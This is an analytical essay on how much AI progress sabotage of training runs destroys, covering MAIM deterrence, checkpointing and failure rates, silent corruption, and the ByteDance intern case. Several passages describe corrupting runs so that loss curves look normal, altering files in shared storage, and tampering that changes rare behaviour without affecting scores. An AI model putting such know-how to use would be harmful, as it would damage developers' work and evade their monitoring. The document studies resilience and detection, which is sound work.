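# How much AI progress an attack destroys when knowledge and people survive

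## What does it mean to say that sabotage only delays AI progress?

Sabotage of AI development takes effort and resources, and it lowers the performance of a rival company or state while leaving the saboteur's own unchanged. The usual target is a training run, the long computation that produces a new AI model. An attacker can stop a run, spoil it or destroy the computers it runs on, but will rarely reach everything else the developer has. The researchers keep their knowledge, copies of the data and of earlier models exist elsewhere, and the developer can use the lost run's methods in the next one. For this reason, many writers on the subject say that sabotage "only delays" progress. The phrase can mean more than one thing, and it matters a good deal which meaning a writer intends.

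The question became practical in March 2025, when Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Under MAIM, states deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. The name echoes nuclear mutual assured destruction, in which a state retaliates after being struck, but a MAIM attack would come before the rival succeeds. The threats escalate from covert interference with a project to open cyberattacks, then to strikes on data centres and wider hostilities.

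Critics asked whether such attacks can do more than delay a rival. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a halt to frontier AI development, concludes that they probably cannot. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, similarly argued that a state can rebuild a destroyed data centre, or train somewhere else in the meantime. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that MAIM aims to forestall superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) "for some years", and need not prevent it to be useful.

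The two sides more or less agree that an attack would delay AI progress, but they disagree about how valuable the delay would be, and estimates of its length are imprecise. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware "for months or years". *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda also from MIRI, lists as open questions how effective each form of sabotage is, whether a state can repeat it, and how long a developer would need to build a data centre or reach a given level of capability.

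Governments may want answers fairly soon. In September 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) reported on a former national security adviser's call to consider attacks on Chinese data centres. A few months earlier, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) urged the United States to make its AI ecosystem more resilient and to stop treating the race as something it must win outright.

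### Runs, weights and checkpoints

A modern AI model consists mostly of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. In a training run, a program sets the weights by repeatedly feeding the model examples, measuring its mistakes and adjusting the weights a little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that pre-training, the stage that uses the most computation, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In a second stage, post-training, developers refine the model with less computation and more human labour. The finished weights are stored as a file, and anyone who has the file can copy it.

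Large training runs often break down without sabotage. *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling*, a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, assumes that each chip fails about once every 50,000 hours. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips has a failure about every half hour. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes failures ranging from the crash of a single chip to an outage across a cluster.

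Engineers protect a training run against failures by saving checkpoints, which are copies of the run's state at one moment. According to *LLMTailor* (2026), which presents a tool for making checkpointing more efficient, a checkpoint includes the weights, the values the training program needs to keep adjusting them, and some bookkeeping. After a failure, the engineers load the latest checkpoint and resume from there. They lose the work done since that save, plus the time it takes to restart the machines.

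Two more terms concern what goes into a run. Compute means computing capacity, or the amount of calculation done with it. Algorithmic progress means improvements in method that reach the same capability with less compute. Researchers often combine the two in a single quantity:

effective compute = efficiency gain from better methods × compute

If a developer keeps the same chips for a year while its methods become ten times as efficient, it can train as though it had ten times as many chips. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives tenfold as its best guess for a year's progress, with a range from 2 to 50 times. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates from 3 to 60 times. The estimates vary too widely to rely on any one of them, but even the low ones imply that methods go out of date quickly. This is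 usually called algorithmic progress, which is slightly misleading because much of the gain may come from better training data.

### Stocks and the flow of work

An AI developer's stocks are the knowledge, staff, data, saved models and hardware it has at a given moment. Some of the knowledge is recorded in code and documents, and some is tacit, meaning skill that people gain through practice and cannot fully write down. The developer's flow is its ongoing work, including any run under way, which draws on these stocks and adds to them.

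An attack that stops a training run interrupts the flow of progress but need not destroy any of the stock already built up. This is what it means to say that sabotage only delays AI progress. Checkpoints are a large part of why the claim is plausible. Each time engineers save the run, they turn some of the flow into stock, which they can copy to another building.

The stocks are not equally safe, though. Data and saved models are files, so an attacker has to find every copy to destroy them. Hardware stands in one place and has no backup. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026) puts the build time of a one-gigawatt data centre at 2.1 years, and the largest known site has the capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip. People can leave or die, taking their tacit knowledge with them.

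The stocks also depend on one another, so knowledge that survives an attack may be worth less without the computing power to use it. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from an estimate that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they removed the main innovations one at a time in small experiments, they could account for less than a factor of 10 of this gain. Adding results from other studies brought the total to less than 100. They concluded that most of the remainder comes from methods whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. In one comparison that Epoch AI reproduces, the transformer, the design behind most current models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in a tiny run and 26 times as efficient in a run thirty times larger.

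If that holds at full scale, a team that keeps its methods but loses most of its chips also loses part of the methods' value, at least until it gets new chips. Whether it holds is quite uncertain, because the experiments were tiny by industrial standards and the extrapolation to large runs covers about five orders of magnitude.

The vulnerable share is the part of a developer's strength that an attack can reach. Economists need this number, or something like it, to include sabotage in a contest model, in which rivals spend resources to raise their chance of winning a prize, because they must assume how much strength one unit of sabotage removes from a rival. If a modeller treats a ruined training run as the ruin of the whole developer, when only a fifth of the developer's strength lay in the run, she overstates the damage fivefold and makes sabotage look much more worthwhile than it is. If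 she counts only the weeks of lost work, she understates the damage in cases where those weeks decide the race.

### Interruption, corruption and destruction

For this accounting the technique of an attack hardly matters. What matters is its effect on the stocks and the flow.

An interruption stops the work without damaging the stocks. The developer loses the work done since its last checkpoint and the time its machines sit idle, which can be far longer. Even with a perfect checkpoint, a developer whose machines are off for a month loses that month.

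Corruption lets the run continue but makes the result worse. The developer has to return to the last checkpoint saved before the damage began, so the loss is about a day of training if the damage is found after a day, and may be most of the run if it is found at the end. The MIRI essay predicts that developers would notice well before the end, because they track a model's performance meticulously during pre-training. That is reasonable for damage that shows up in the performance figures. It is less reassuring for tampering that changes how a model behaves in rare situations without affecting its scores, since every checkpoint saved after such tampering contains the fault.

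Destroying a developer's hardware slows its AI progress until it replaces what it lost. The size of the slowdown depends on how much of the hardware the attacker reached. A developer's chips may be spread across many sites run by different operators, and the MIRI essay treats any attack that doesn't reach nearly all of them as only a slowdown.

A single attack can combine these effects. A strike on a data centre interrupts the run inside it and also destroys the saved models if the only copies were on site. Epoch AI notes that copies held in the memory of neighbouring chips are enough when one machine fails, but a fire or site-wide power cut requires storage elsewhere.

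### What "only a delay" can mean

Suppose a developer's capability rises by one level a month, so that it would reach level 12 in month 12 without interruption. At the end of month 6, an attack stops all work for three months. The developer resumes at the end of month 9, still at level 6. The table shows when it reaches each of three later levels, depending on how fast it works after resuming. The numbers are invented to illustrate the pattern.

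| Level | No attack | Old pace (1 level a month) | Faster pace (1.25) until level with the old schedule | Slower pace (0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | month 12 | month 15 | month 13.8 | month 15.7 |
| 18 | month 18 | month 21 | month 18.6 | month 22.3 |
| 24 | month 24 | month 27 | month 24 | month 29 |

At the old pace, the developer reaches every level three months late and never catches up. At the faster pace, the delay shrinks to under two months at level 12 and is gone by month 21. The developer could well move faster the second time, because it is repeating work it has already done and its methods have improved in the meantime.

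If an attack leaves a developer progressing more slowly even after work resumes, the gap between where it is and where it would have been keeps growing. This is a lasting loss, meaning damage that still affects capability or the outcome of a race after recovery should have ended. The loss of staff or irreplaceable hardware, or further attacks, could have this effect. In the war games that the MIRI essay mentions, the players for the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both sides kept advancing at a reduced speed. The essay acknowledges that the sample is limited, and a war game mostly reflects what its designers assumed about recovery, so the games illustrate the pattern without showing that it would occur.

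An attack can also cause a lasting loss without changing the developer's pace. Suppose a rival reaches level 12 in month 14, and whoever gets there first wins something the loser can never take back. Without the attack, our developer gets there in month 12 and wins by two months. With catch-up after the attack, it still wins narrowly. At its old pace, it arrives in month 15 and loses for good, even though the attack only delayed it by three months.

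People who say that sabotage only delays progress usually have a milestone in mind. Suppose a developer advances one level a month and sabotage sets it back three months. It still reaches level 12, but in month 15 instead of month 12. A delay that is never caught up looks much worse if we compare levels on a given date. The developer is at level 21 instead of 24 in month 24, at level 33 instead of 36 in month 36, and three levels behind for as long as progress continues. The gap would close by itself only if progress hit a ceiling, which the developer would reach three months late.

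The size of such a gap can be roughly estimated from how fast effective compute grows. If it grows by a factor *g* each year, a developer that is *d* years behind has 1/*g*<sup>*d*</sup> of the effective compute it would otherwise have had. Epoch AI estimates that the compute in frontier training runs grows fivefold a year. Multiplying that by the tenfold guess for better methods gives a *g* of 50, so a standing delay of three months leaves the developer with about 2.7 times less effective compute. The low and high ends of the range for methods give factors of 1.8 and 4.

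This assumes that neither compute nor methods advanced during the three months. If the researchers kept improving their methods while the machines were idle, only compute lags, and the factor drops to 1.5.

The same three-month delay would matter more if AI progress sped up. In a comment under the article by Wildeford and Delaney, a defender of MAIM argued that a small delay could become a large gap in capability once AI systems replace human AI researchers. By the formula, if effective compute grew at twice today's exponential rate, a three-month delay would leave the developer with about one-seventh of the effective compute it would otherwise have had.

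## How much of a training run is lost when it is stopped or corrupted?

Large training runs often fail by accident, so developers are used to losing part of a run. An attack that stops a run but leaves its checkpoints intact has much the same effect as a hardware fault, so records of accidental failures are a good guide to how much progress it would destroy. They are a less reliable guide to the effects of corruption, which can do most of its damage before anyone notices it.

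### What accidents already cost

Epoch AI assumes that each chip fails about once every 50,000 hours. At that rate, a cluster of 16,384 chips has a failure about every 3 hours, and a cluster of a million chips has one every 3 minutes. Epoch AI took the rate from the training of Llama 3.1, a model that Meta released in 2024, so the figure is old for this field. *MoFa* (2025), a paper on predicting the performance of large training runs, reports that Meta had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days of that training.

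Besides redoing lost work and restarting, the cluster spends time saving checkpoints. Epoch AI estimates that saving checkpoints and redoing lost work took about 2.1% of the Llama run. Restarts would add a little under 3% if each took five minutes, which is Epoch AI's rough figure.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives newer figures from Meta. A training job on about 32,000 chips had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. At the usual eight chips per server, that is about nine interruptions a day. The job still spent 95–97% of its total running time on productive training. Engineers call this share goodput, and another Meta paper, *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025), defines it the same way.

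The losses are much larger at 100,000 chips, where Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes and restarting the whole cluster takes up to 10. A 10-minute restart leaves only 8 of every 18 minutes for training, or 44%, before counting any work the cluster has to redo. They propose dividing the chips into 10 to 20 groups, each with its own full copy of the model, so that when a chip fails, only its group restarts and the rest keep training. In a test on 98,000 chips, this cut the stall after a failure from 10 minutes to 3 and raised the share of time spent training to 80%.

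This seems to conflict with Epoch AI's calculation that a run like Llama's could grow to about 70 million chips before failures took up more time than training. The main difference is that Epoch AI's formula includes the time spent saving progress and redoing lost work, which stays small if saving is fast, but leaves out the time spent restarting. Meta's engineers found that reconnecting the chips takes about 17 seconds with 16,000 of them and about 200 seconds with 98,000, and that the first training step after a restart can take several minutes more. The failure rates also differ, though by less. One failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 chips equals one per chip every 30,000 hours.

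A developer that already recovers from nine interruptions a day will lose little time to one more. To cause a serious delay, an attack has to keep the machines off for much longer than a fault does, damage the checkpoints, or go unnoticed.

### How often to save

A developer that saves too rarely loses a lot of work at each failure, and one that saves too often spends its time saving. Suppose a save takes *c* minutes, the cluster saves every *t* minutes, and failures come every *M* minutes on average. Saving then takes up a share *c*/*t* of the time. A failure is equally likely at any point between two saves, so on average it destroys *t*/2 minutes of work, and redoing that work takes up a share *t*/(2*M*). The sum of the two shares is smallest when they are equal, which gives

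best interval = √(2 × time to save × mean time between failures)

John Young published this formula in 1974, and Epoch AI derives the same one for AI training. If a save takes 1 minute and failures come every 180 minutes, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 1 × 180), or about 19 minutes. An average failure then loses roughly 10 minutes of work, plus the time to restart.

Saving and redoing lost work together take about 10.5% of the time in this example. Faster saving reduces that share considerably. Epoch AI estimates that a save in the Llama run took about 2.5 seconds, which shortens the best interval between saves to 4 minutes.

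The time lost to saving and redoing work grows with the square root of the failure rate, provided the developer adjusts how often it saves. If failures in the example became four times as frequent, this loss would double to 21% of the developer's time. Restart time grows in direct proportion to the number of failures, so at 10 minutes per restart it would rise from under 6% of the time to 22%.

The formula assumes that failures arrive at random at a steady average rate. *PHOENIX* (2026), which presents a faster recovery method, notes that failures can also come in bursts. An attacker can also choose when to strike, but for a single stop this gains very little. At the worst time, just before a save, the developer loses 19 minutes of work instead of the average 10. Under Meta's new method, the cluster writes a checkpoint to permanent storage every 100 steps, and each step takes about 20 seconds,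 so even a badly timed stop of the whole cluster would destroy only about half an hour of work if the storage survived.

### A 90-day run stopped on day 60

Suppose, for illustration, that an attack stops a developer's planned 90-day run on day 60. The newest surviving checkpoint is one day old, and the developer needs five days to work out what happened, secure its machines and restart. It then has to repeat one day of training, so the run finishes on day 96, six days late.

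Five days is far longer than Meta's 10 minutes, but a developer that suspects an attack can't simply swap in a spare server and resume. It has to satisfy itself that the attacker won't do the same thing again. If managers or government investigators kept the machines off for a month, the delay would be 31 days, only one of which would be spent redoing work done since the last checkpoint. The length of the shutdown depends about as much on security procedures and how worried the people in charge are as on engineering.

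The developer might also run out of spare servers. Epoch AI calculates that a cluster of a million chips needs about 480 spare servers, under half a percent of the total, if replacing a broken one takes a day. That is enough to cover 20 failures an hour. An attack that disabled several thousand servers at once would use up the spares, and the restart would have to wait for repairs.

If the attack destroys every copy of the run's saved state, the developer has to redo 60 days of work on top of the five-day restart. With the same methods, the run finishes on day 155, 65 days late.

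The rerun would probably use better methods, though, because a run more or less fixes its methods at the start and researchers keep finding better ones while it is under way. If methods become ten times as efficient in a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, they improve by a factor of about 1.5 in 65 days. The rerun then takes about 60 days instead of 90, and the delay falls to about 35 days. The delay is about 55 days at the low end of Epoch AI's range, 2 times a year, and about 20 days at the high end, 50 times a year. The actual delays would probably be a little longer, since a developer has to test new methods before using them in a run of this size.

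An accident is extremely unlikely to destroy every copy. By Epoch AI's formula for copies in the memory of neighbouring chips, keeping three copies instead of two makes such a loss about four million times less likely in a cluster of 1,000 chips. But the formula assumes that the copies fail independently, which they won't if an attack hits the whole building.

An engineer deliberately deleted 89 terabytes of company data over 17 hours to make room for private work, according to the Chongqing news site 华龙网's *员工为干私活腾空间用代码17小时删光公司89TB数据，被判赔20.4万元* (2026). The Chinese technology news site IT之家's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) describes the case as Beijing's first criminal case over damage to an AI model. The court sentenced the engineer to five years and ten months in prison and ordered the engineer to pay the employer about 204,000 yuan, or roughly $30,000. The sum is small for so much data,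 and it may well reflect the costs the company could prove in court more than the work its staff had to repeat.

### Corruption that nobody notices

With corruption, the loss depends mostly on when the developer finds out:

time lost = time from the last good checkpoint to detection + time to investigate and restart

Frequent saving does almost nothing to reduce the loss from corruption. The developer can return to a save from just before the corruption began, but still loses the training done between then and its detection.

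Suppose corruption begins on day 20 of the same 90-day run, and the developer again needs five days to investigate and restart. The developer can resume from the day-20 checkpoint with the old methods or start over with the methods available by then. The table shows the delay under each choice, assuming methods become ten times as efficient in a year.

| Day of detection | Delay if the developer resumes from day 20 | Delay if it starts afresh with better methods |
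|---|---|---|
| 21 | 6 days | 12 days |
| 40 | 25 days | 23 days |
| 60 | 45 days | 35 days |
| 90 | 75 days | 54 days |
| 120 | 105 days | 76 days |

If the developer notices within a day, the corruption delays it no more than an open stop would. By day 40, finishing the old run from the old checkpoint takes slightly longer than doing a new one. On these assumptions, a developer that detects corruption on day 60 would finish sooner by starting a new run than by resuming from any checkpoint from the first 30 days. Its delay is therefore at most about 35 days, however early the corruption began.

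The ceiling depends heavily on how fast methods improve. If their efficiency only doubles in a year, the day-20 checkpoint is still worth using on day 60, and the ceiling rises to about 55 days.

Covert interference is among the least likely to start a war of the threats that Hendrycks and colleagues describe under MAIM, but it may still cause a long delay. In these examples, a stop that everyone notices sets the run back six days if a recent checkpoint survives, while corruption that lasts until the end of the run sets it back nearly two months.

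### How long detection takes

The best technical evidence on detection comes from accidents called silent data corruption, in which a faulty chip gives a wrong answer without an error message and training continues with the wrong number. Salpekar and colleagues list 678 interruptions in Meta's job on 32,000 chips, 37 of them caused by numerical errors and silent corruption.

Those 37 interruptions took up a disproportionate amount of human attention. Meta has a tool for faults that make the whole job hang. It can analyse the cluster in under five seconds, and in a test with about 1,500 deliberate failures it identified the right server 97.8% of the time. For numerical errors and silent corruption, engineers often had to investigate by hand, and finding the cause took between several hours and several days. They eventually traced all 37 interruptions to seven servers. In one case the visible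 damage was a sudden jump in 32 of the model's two trillion weights.

Meta's engineers caught all of these cases. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) suggests what they might miss. It compares models trained on machines with real hardware faults to models trained on healthy machines. The loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce, was about the same on both, but the weights drifted away from those of the healthy run and settled on a different solution.

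An engineer who watched only the loss would have seen nothing wrong, so a normal loss curve is weak evidence that nothing has interfered with a run. The drift does not prove that the models were worse, since two healthy runs with slightly different settings would also end up with different weights.

Later experiments found that the effects vary widely. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) studied permanent and intermittent hardware faults. The loss often looked normal despite the corruption, but faults of the same class could also make it spike and ruin the run. The outcome depended heavily on which machine was faulty and where in the machine the fault was. *TrainSDC* (2026) adds that some errors fade as training continues, while others keep distorting later updates. The errors that cause the biggest immediate disturbance don't always do the most lasting harm, so a developer can't use the size of the first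 symptom to decide how far back to roll the run.

Detecting corruption early can keep the loss very small. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) proposes a low-compute test for suspicious updates to the weights. When the test flagged an update, repeating the latest training step was enough to limit the harm. A step in Meta's largest runs takes about 20 seconds, so the same error could in principle destroy anywhere from 20 seconds to most of the run, depending on how soon it is detected. However, the largest model in the paper had 1.3 billion weights, less than a thousandth as many as Meta's largest, so the test may not work as well at Meta's scale.

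It is unclear how much of this applies to sabotage. A saboteur would probably try to hide, so detection could take longer than it does for accidental hardware faults. But a saboteur also has to get into the system and may leave traces there that a faulty chip would not, so engineers looking for an intruder have more evidence than the model's behaviour.

### The ByteDance case

In August 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern for interfering with the training of AI models. According to rumours on Chinese social media, the interference involved 8,000 chips and caused up to $10 million in damage. Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, reported that ByteDance called these figures "seriously exaggerated" and said its commercial projects and large models were unaffected.

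ByteDance then sued the intern for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million). Legal experts thought this was in line with the company's direct losses, including wasted computing power, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). The court rejected that claim and ordered the intern to pay 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) for breach of contract, according to *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) by 凤凰网科技, the technology desk of the Chinese news group Phoenix. ByteDance has appealed, and the case was still open in October 2026.

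The highest of these figures is more than a hundred times the lowest, and none of them measures lost progress. The intern has said the award equals his three years of wages plus some of the company's legal costs. If so, the award has little to do with the damage to the models.

The two sides also disagree about how long the interference lasted. ByteDance dated it to June and July 2024. The intern says he interfered with one colleague's jobs about five times over roughly ten days. A group of former colleagues, three of whom signed their names, say it affected two projects over four months. One was a research project that used no more than 100 chips, and the other was a video-generation model in which the company was investing heavily. The colleagues' account comes from one side of a dispute still before the courts, but it is the only detailed description of the recovery.

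In that account, the colleagues quickly noticed that something was wrong, because runs crashed for no clear reason and the same code worked one time and failed the next. But they could not find the cause. Staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns looking for it, according to *被字节开除的田柯宇称“模型投毒”为朴素的正义 投毒事件受害者发声反驳* (2026), a report by another Chinese technology outlet, 快科技. On 30 July a team member found altered code on one machine, more or less by chance, and login records then pointed to the intern.

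After noticing a problem, a developer still has to find its cause, which can take far longer. MIRI predicts that a developer would notice sabotage well before the end of a run. Even if that is right, the developer could then spend weeks working out whether the problem was caused by the hardware, the data, the settings or its own code. When a change seemed to fix the training, the ByteDance team could not be sure that it had, because the fault came and went anyway.

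A frontier training run would probably fare better than these projects did. Research projects try new methods that often fail for innocent reasons, so sabotage is easy to mistake for bad luck. In a large pre-training run, engineers know much better what normal progress looks like, and an unexplained fault costs so much that they have good reason to find its cause.

The two projects seem to have lost mostly people's time. The former colleagues say they spent months reading logs, repeating runs and trying to reproduce faults on other machines. The video project still produced a paper. We can't tell from either side's account how much sooner it would have done so without the interference, since the team kept working throughout and some of that work must have been useful.

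### Which saved state can the developer trust?

The smaller ByteDance project recovered before anyone had found the culprit. Its author downloaded a fresh copy of a required file from a public site outside the company, and training worked again. The team later found that someone had altered the copy in the company's shared storage. Resuming from an earlier checkpoint alone would not have fixed this, because the run would have loaded the same bad file.

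A developer that finds one alteration has to suspect others, and may come to doubt the training data, the code and older checkpoints, even sound ones. Suppose corruption began on day 50 of the 90-day run and the developer discovers it on day 60, but can vouch only for checkpoints up to day 35. It has to redo 25 days of work instead of 10. The extra 15 days come entirely from not knowing when the damage started. If the machines stand idle during an investigation to find the true date, the investigation saves time only if it takes less than 15 days.

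In principle, a developer can sometimes test a checkpoint by repeating the training from the previous checkpoint and comparing the results. Meta's engineers use the same approach to find servers that are probably faulty. They built a version of their training program that gives exactly the same result every time, given the same data, and they run it on different servers to look for results that don't match.

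Repeating a whole run to check it takes at least as much computation as the original, and can take more because the engineers had to switch off some optimisations to make the results repeatable. A developer would have to settle for checking samples instead. Repetition also catches only errors in calculation. If someone has altered the data or the code, every repeat will produce the same bad result. To catch that, the developer needs a clean record of what the data and code should be, kept where the attacker could not reach it.

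Regular audits can limit the loss, in much the same way as checkpoints do for ordinary failures. Suppose the developer checks everything thoroughly at fixed intervals and, when it finds corruption, goes back to the last state that passed. It then loses the whole interval instead of half of it, so the 2 drops out of Young's formula:

best interval between audits = √(time per audit × mean time between corruptions)

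If an audit takes a quarter of a day and corruption happens once every 100 days, the developer should audit every five days. The audits and the repeated work would together take about a tenth of its time. Engineers can estimate the rate of hardware faults from experience and choose the interval accordingly, but they mostly have to guess the rate of sabotage. An audit also catches only the kinds of tampering its designers thought to look for.

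Even an attack that changes nothing can delay a training run. If a developer finds that an intruder had access to its training cluster for a month, it may need days to confirm that the model is sound, and it may still go back to an earlier checkpoint.

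## Which parts of AI progress lie outside the attacked run?

In the worst version of the 90-day example, an attacker destroys every checkpoint and the developer has to train the model again from day one. How much the rerun sets the developer back depends on what else the attack destroys.

### What a developer has besides the run

The table lists a developer's main assets other than hardware. Developers seldom publish their backup arrangements, so the entries are rough judgements based on ordinary engineering practice. Training environments are automatically scored practice tasks that developers use in post-training. The model attempts each task many times, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely.

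| Asset | Location | Likely copies | What could destroy it | Time to rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of released models | Every site that serves customers, plus backups | Dozens or more | Someone with control of all the sites at once | One training run, so weeks to months |
| Weights of unreleased models | Restricted storage | A few | Loss of that storage and its backup | One training run |
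| Training data | Bulk storage near the training cluster | Two or three, because of the size | Deletion, or a fire if there is no second site | Weeks for public text, many months for data that people wrote or graded to order |
| Code | A central repository and engineers' own machines | Hundreds, many of them partial | Almost nothing; tampering is the likelier harm | Days, from a surviving copy |
| Experimental results | Logs, internal documents, memory | One or two of the full logs | Deletion of the logs | Months to repeat everything, but a team would repeat only part |
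| Algorithmic insights | People's heads, code, notes, published papers | Many | Loss of many researchers at once | Days if a rival has published the method, possibly years if not |
| Training environments | Code repositories and the servers that run them | Several | Deletion, or loss of outside software they depend on | Weeks to months |
| Staff | Offices and homes | None | Death, resignation or a rival's job offers | Months to hire, perhaps a year or more to learn the work |

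Model weights take up little storage for the effort that goes into producing them. Epoch AI assumes that the full state of a training run takes 12 bytes per weight, or about 4.9 terabytes for the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion weights. The finished weights alone take about 0.8 terabytes at two bytes each, which fits on one ordinary disk. A developer with customers on several continents has to keep copies in many places, so an attacker has little chance of destroying every copy of a released model.

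Older models also help make new ones by writing code, generating training data and, increasingly, running experiments. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how they divide their compute, and gives a snapshot from inside the company. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), AI-driven research took about 12% of Anthropic's research compute in one week of July 2026. A developer that lost its best internal model would therefore lose some research capacity.

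Data is more vulnerable than weights because it takes up more space and developers have less reason to copy it. The engineer in the Beijing case, working alone, deleted 89 terabytes. A developer can collect public web text again, but it can't get records of how customers use its models from anyone else.

The experimental results are mostly failures, which are worth keeping because researchers publish them far less often than successes. A team that lost both its logs and its people would therefore repeat many of the same failed experiments. If it lost only the logs, its researchers would still remember the main conclusions and would have to repeat only the experiments whose details matter.

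Staff are the one asset with no copies, although colleagues' knowledge overlaps. They accounted for a much smaller share of expenses than research compute at two Chinese developers, according to figures Epoch AI took from their stock-market filings. The shares were about 15% for staff and 45% for research compute at MiniMax, and 23% and 59% at Z.ai. These shares are a poor measure of what an attacker could destroy, because a salary reflects a year's work and not how long a replacement would need to learn it. The history of universities that lost scientists or buildings is a better guide.

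### How developers divide their compute

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how much of three developers' research and development (R&D) compute went into final runs, the runs that produced released models. The rest went to trial runs at various sizes, artificial training data, basic research and unreleased models. The table combines their results with Epoch AI's figures for the cost of serving customers.

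| Developer and period | R&D compute | Share of it for final runs | Compute for serving customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $1.8 billion |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | no estimate | $2.7 billion |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | 22.6% | $38 million |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183 million | 12.3% | $9 million |

For MiniMax and Z.ai, the final-run shares cover twelve-month periods that start somewhat earlier than the dates shown.

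More recent accounts are consistent with this. Downing (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. Most of it went to R&D, and less than a third went to serving customers.

The OpenAI estimate has some weaknesses. It comes from press reports of investor documents, which included projections for the last quarter of the year. The documents listed $3 billion for training and another $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which implies $2 billion of actual research spending in 2024. If OpenAI spread the cost over three years, the R&D total is $6 billion and the share for final runs drops to 8%.

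MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, whose final run cost somewhere between $5 million and $51 million. Without that model family, the company's share is about 12%, close to those of the other two companies.

A bigger problem is that all of these shares measure spending rather than computation. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because machines sit idle between jobs and some jobs fail. If experiments got half as much computation per dollar as final runs do, OpenAI's final runs would account for about 17.5% of its R&D computation, which is still a small share.

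The final training run's share of R&D compute may also have fallen after 2024. Epoch AI estimated that the final run for GPT-5, released in 2025, used less compute than the one for GPT-4.5, while OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was on course to grow from about $5 billion to $9 billion. Epoch AI thought the dip in training compute was temporary and expected the next flagship model to use more than GPT-4.5.

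If nine-tenths of research compute goes to something other than final runs, a developer learns much of what it will know about a model before the final run begins. That split is the best quantitative evidence that an attack reaching only the final run can destroy only a small share of progress. OpenAI's final runs made up about 7% of its total compute spending in 2024, including the cost of serving customers.

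Putting 7% straight into a contest model would be a mistake, though, because much of the value of the other 93% depends on the final run. The final run is also the only full-size experiment, and a developer learns from it whether methods that worked in small trials still work at scale. An attack on day 10 prevents most of that learning. By day 60, the staff have seen two months of results, and they keep that knowledge even if they lose every checkpoint.

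### Why a rerun costs less than the original

A developer that loses a training run doesn't have to repeat the research that led to it. If OpenAI had lost all its final training runs for 2024 and repeated each one exactly, it would have needed about half a billion dollars of extra compute, a tenth of what it had spent on the R&D that produced them.

Repeating a training run with the same chips and methods takes as long as the original, even if the run used only a small share of the research budget. Epoch AI estimates that the GPT-4.5 run used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. A developer could speed up the repeat by taking chips away from experiments or customers. It has plenty of these chips in total, but a large run needs chips with fast connections between them, and many will be in the wrong place. Stopping experiments also delays the next model, which offsets some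 of the time saved.

Better methods save time as well as money, and how much they save depends on the pace of algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues started from a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, which is about 2.5 times a year, while Epoch AI's recent best guess is 10 times a year. The compute needed for a given capability halves about every nine months at the historical rate and in under four months at Epoch AI's.

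A rerun that starts five months after the original did would need about 70% of the original compute at the historical rate, and about 40% at Epoch AI's best guess. These savings assume that the developer only wants to reach the same capability as before. Many developers would probably keep the run as long as planned, losing more time but getting a better model.

To the extent that the gain comes from better training data, part of the "knowledge" assumed to survive is a set of large files, which survive only if the data store does.

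In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI gave a widely quoted estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. This is what a user pays to run a model that gets that score, so it differs from the tenfold guess for methods, although the numbers are close. Cheaper hardware and price competition lower it, as well as better methods. A developer can also lower the running cost by spending more on training, since a small model trained for longer can match a larger one. The estimate therefore doesn't belong in this calculation, because a 13-fold fall in running cost doesn't mean that a ruined training run would cost a thirteenth as much to repeat a year later.

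### Insights that need scale to pay off

The discussion so far has assumed that the surviving knowledge keeps its full value. The main reason to doubt this is Gundlach and colleagues' finding that most of the historical gain depends on the size of the run.

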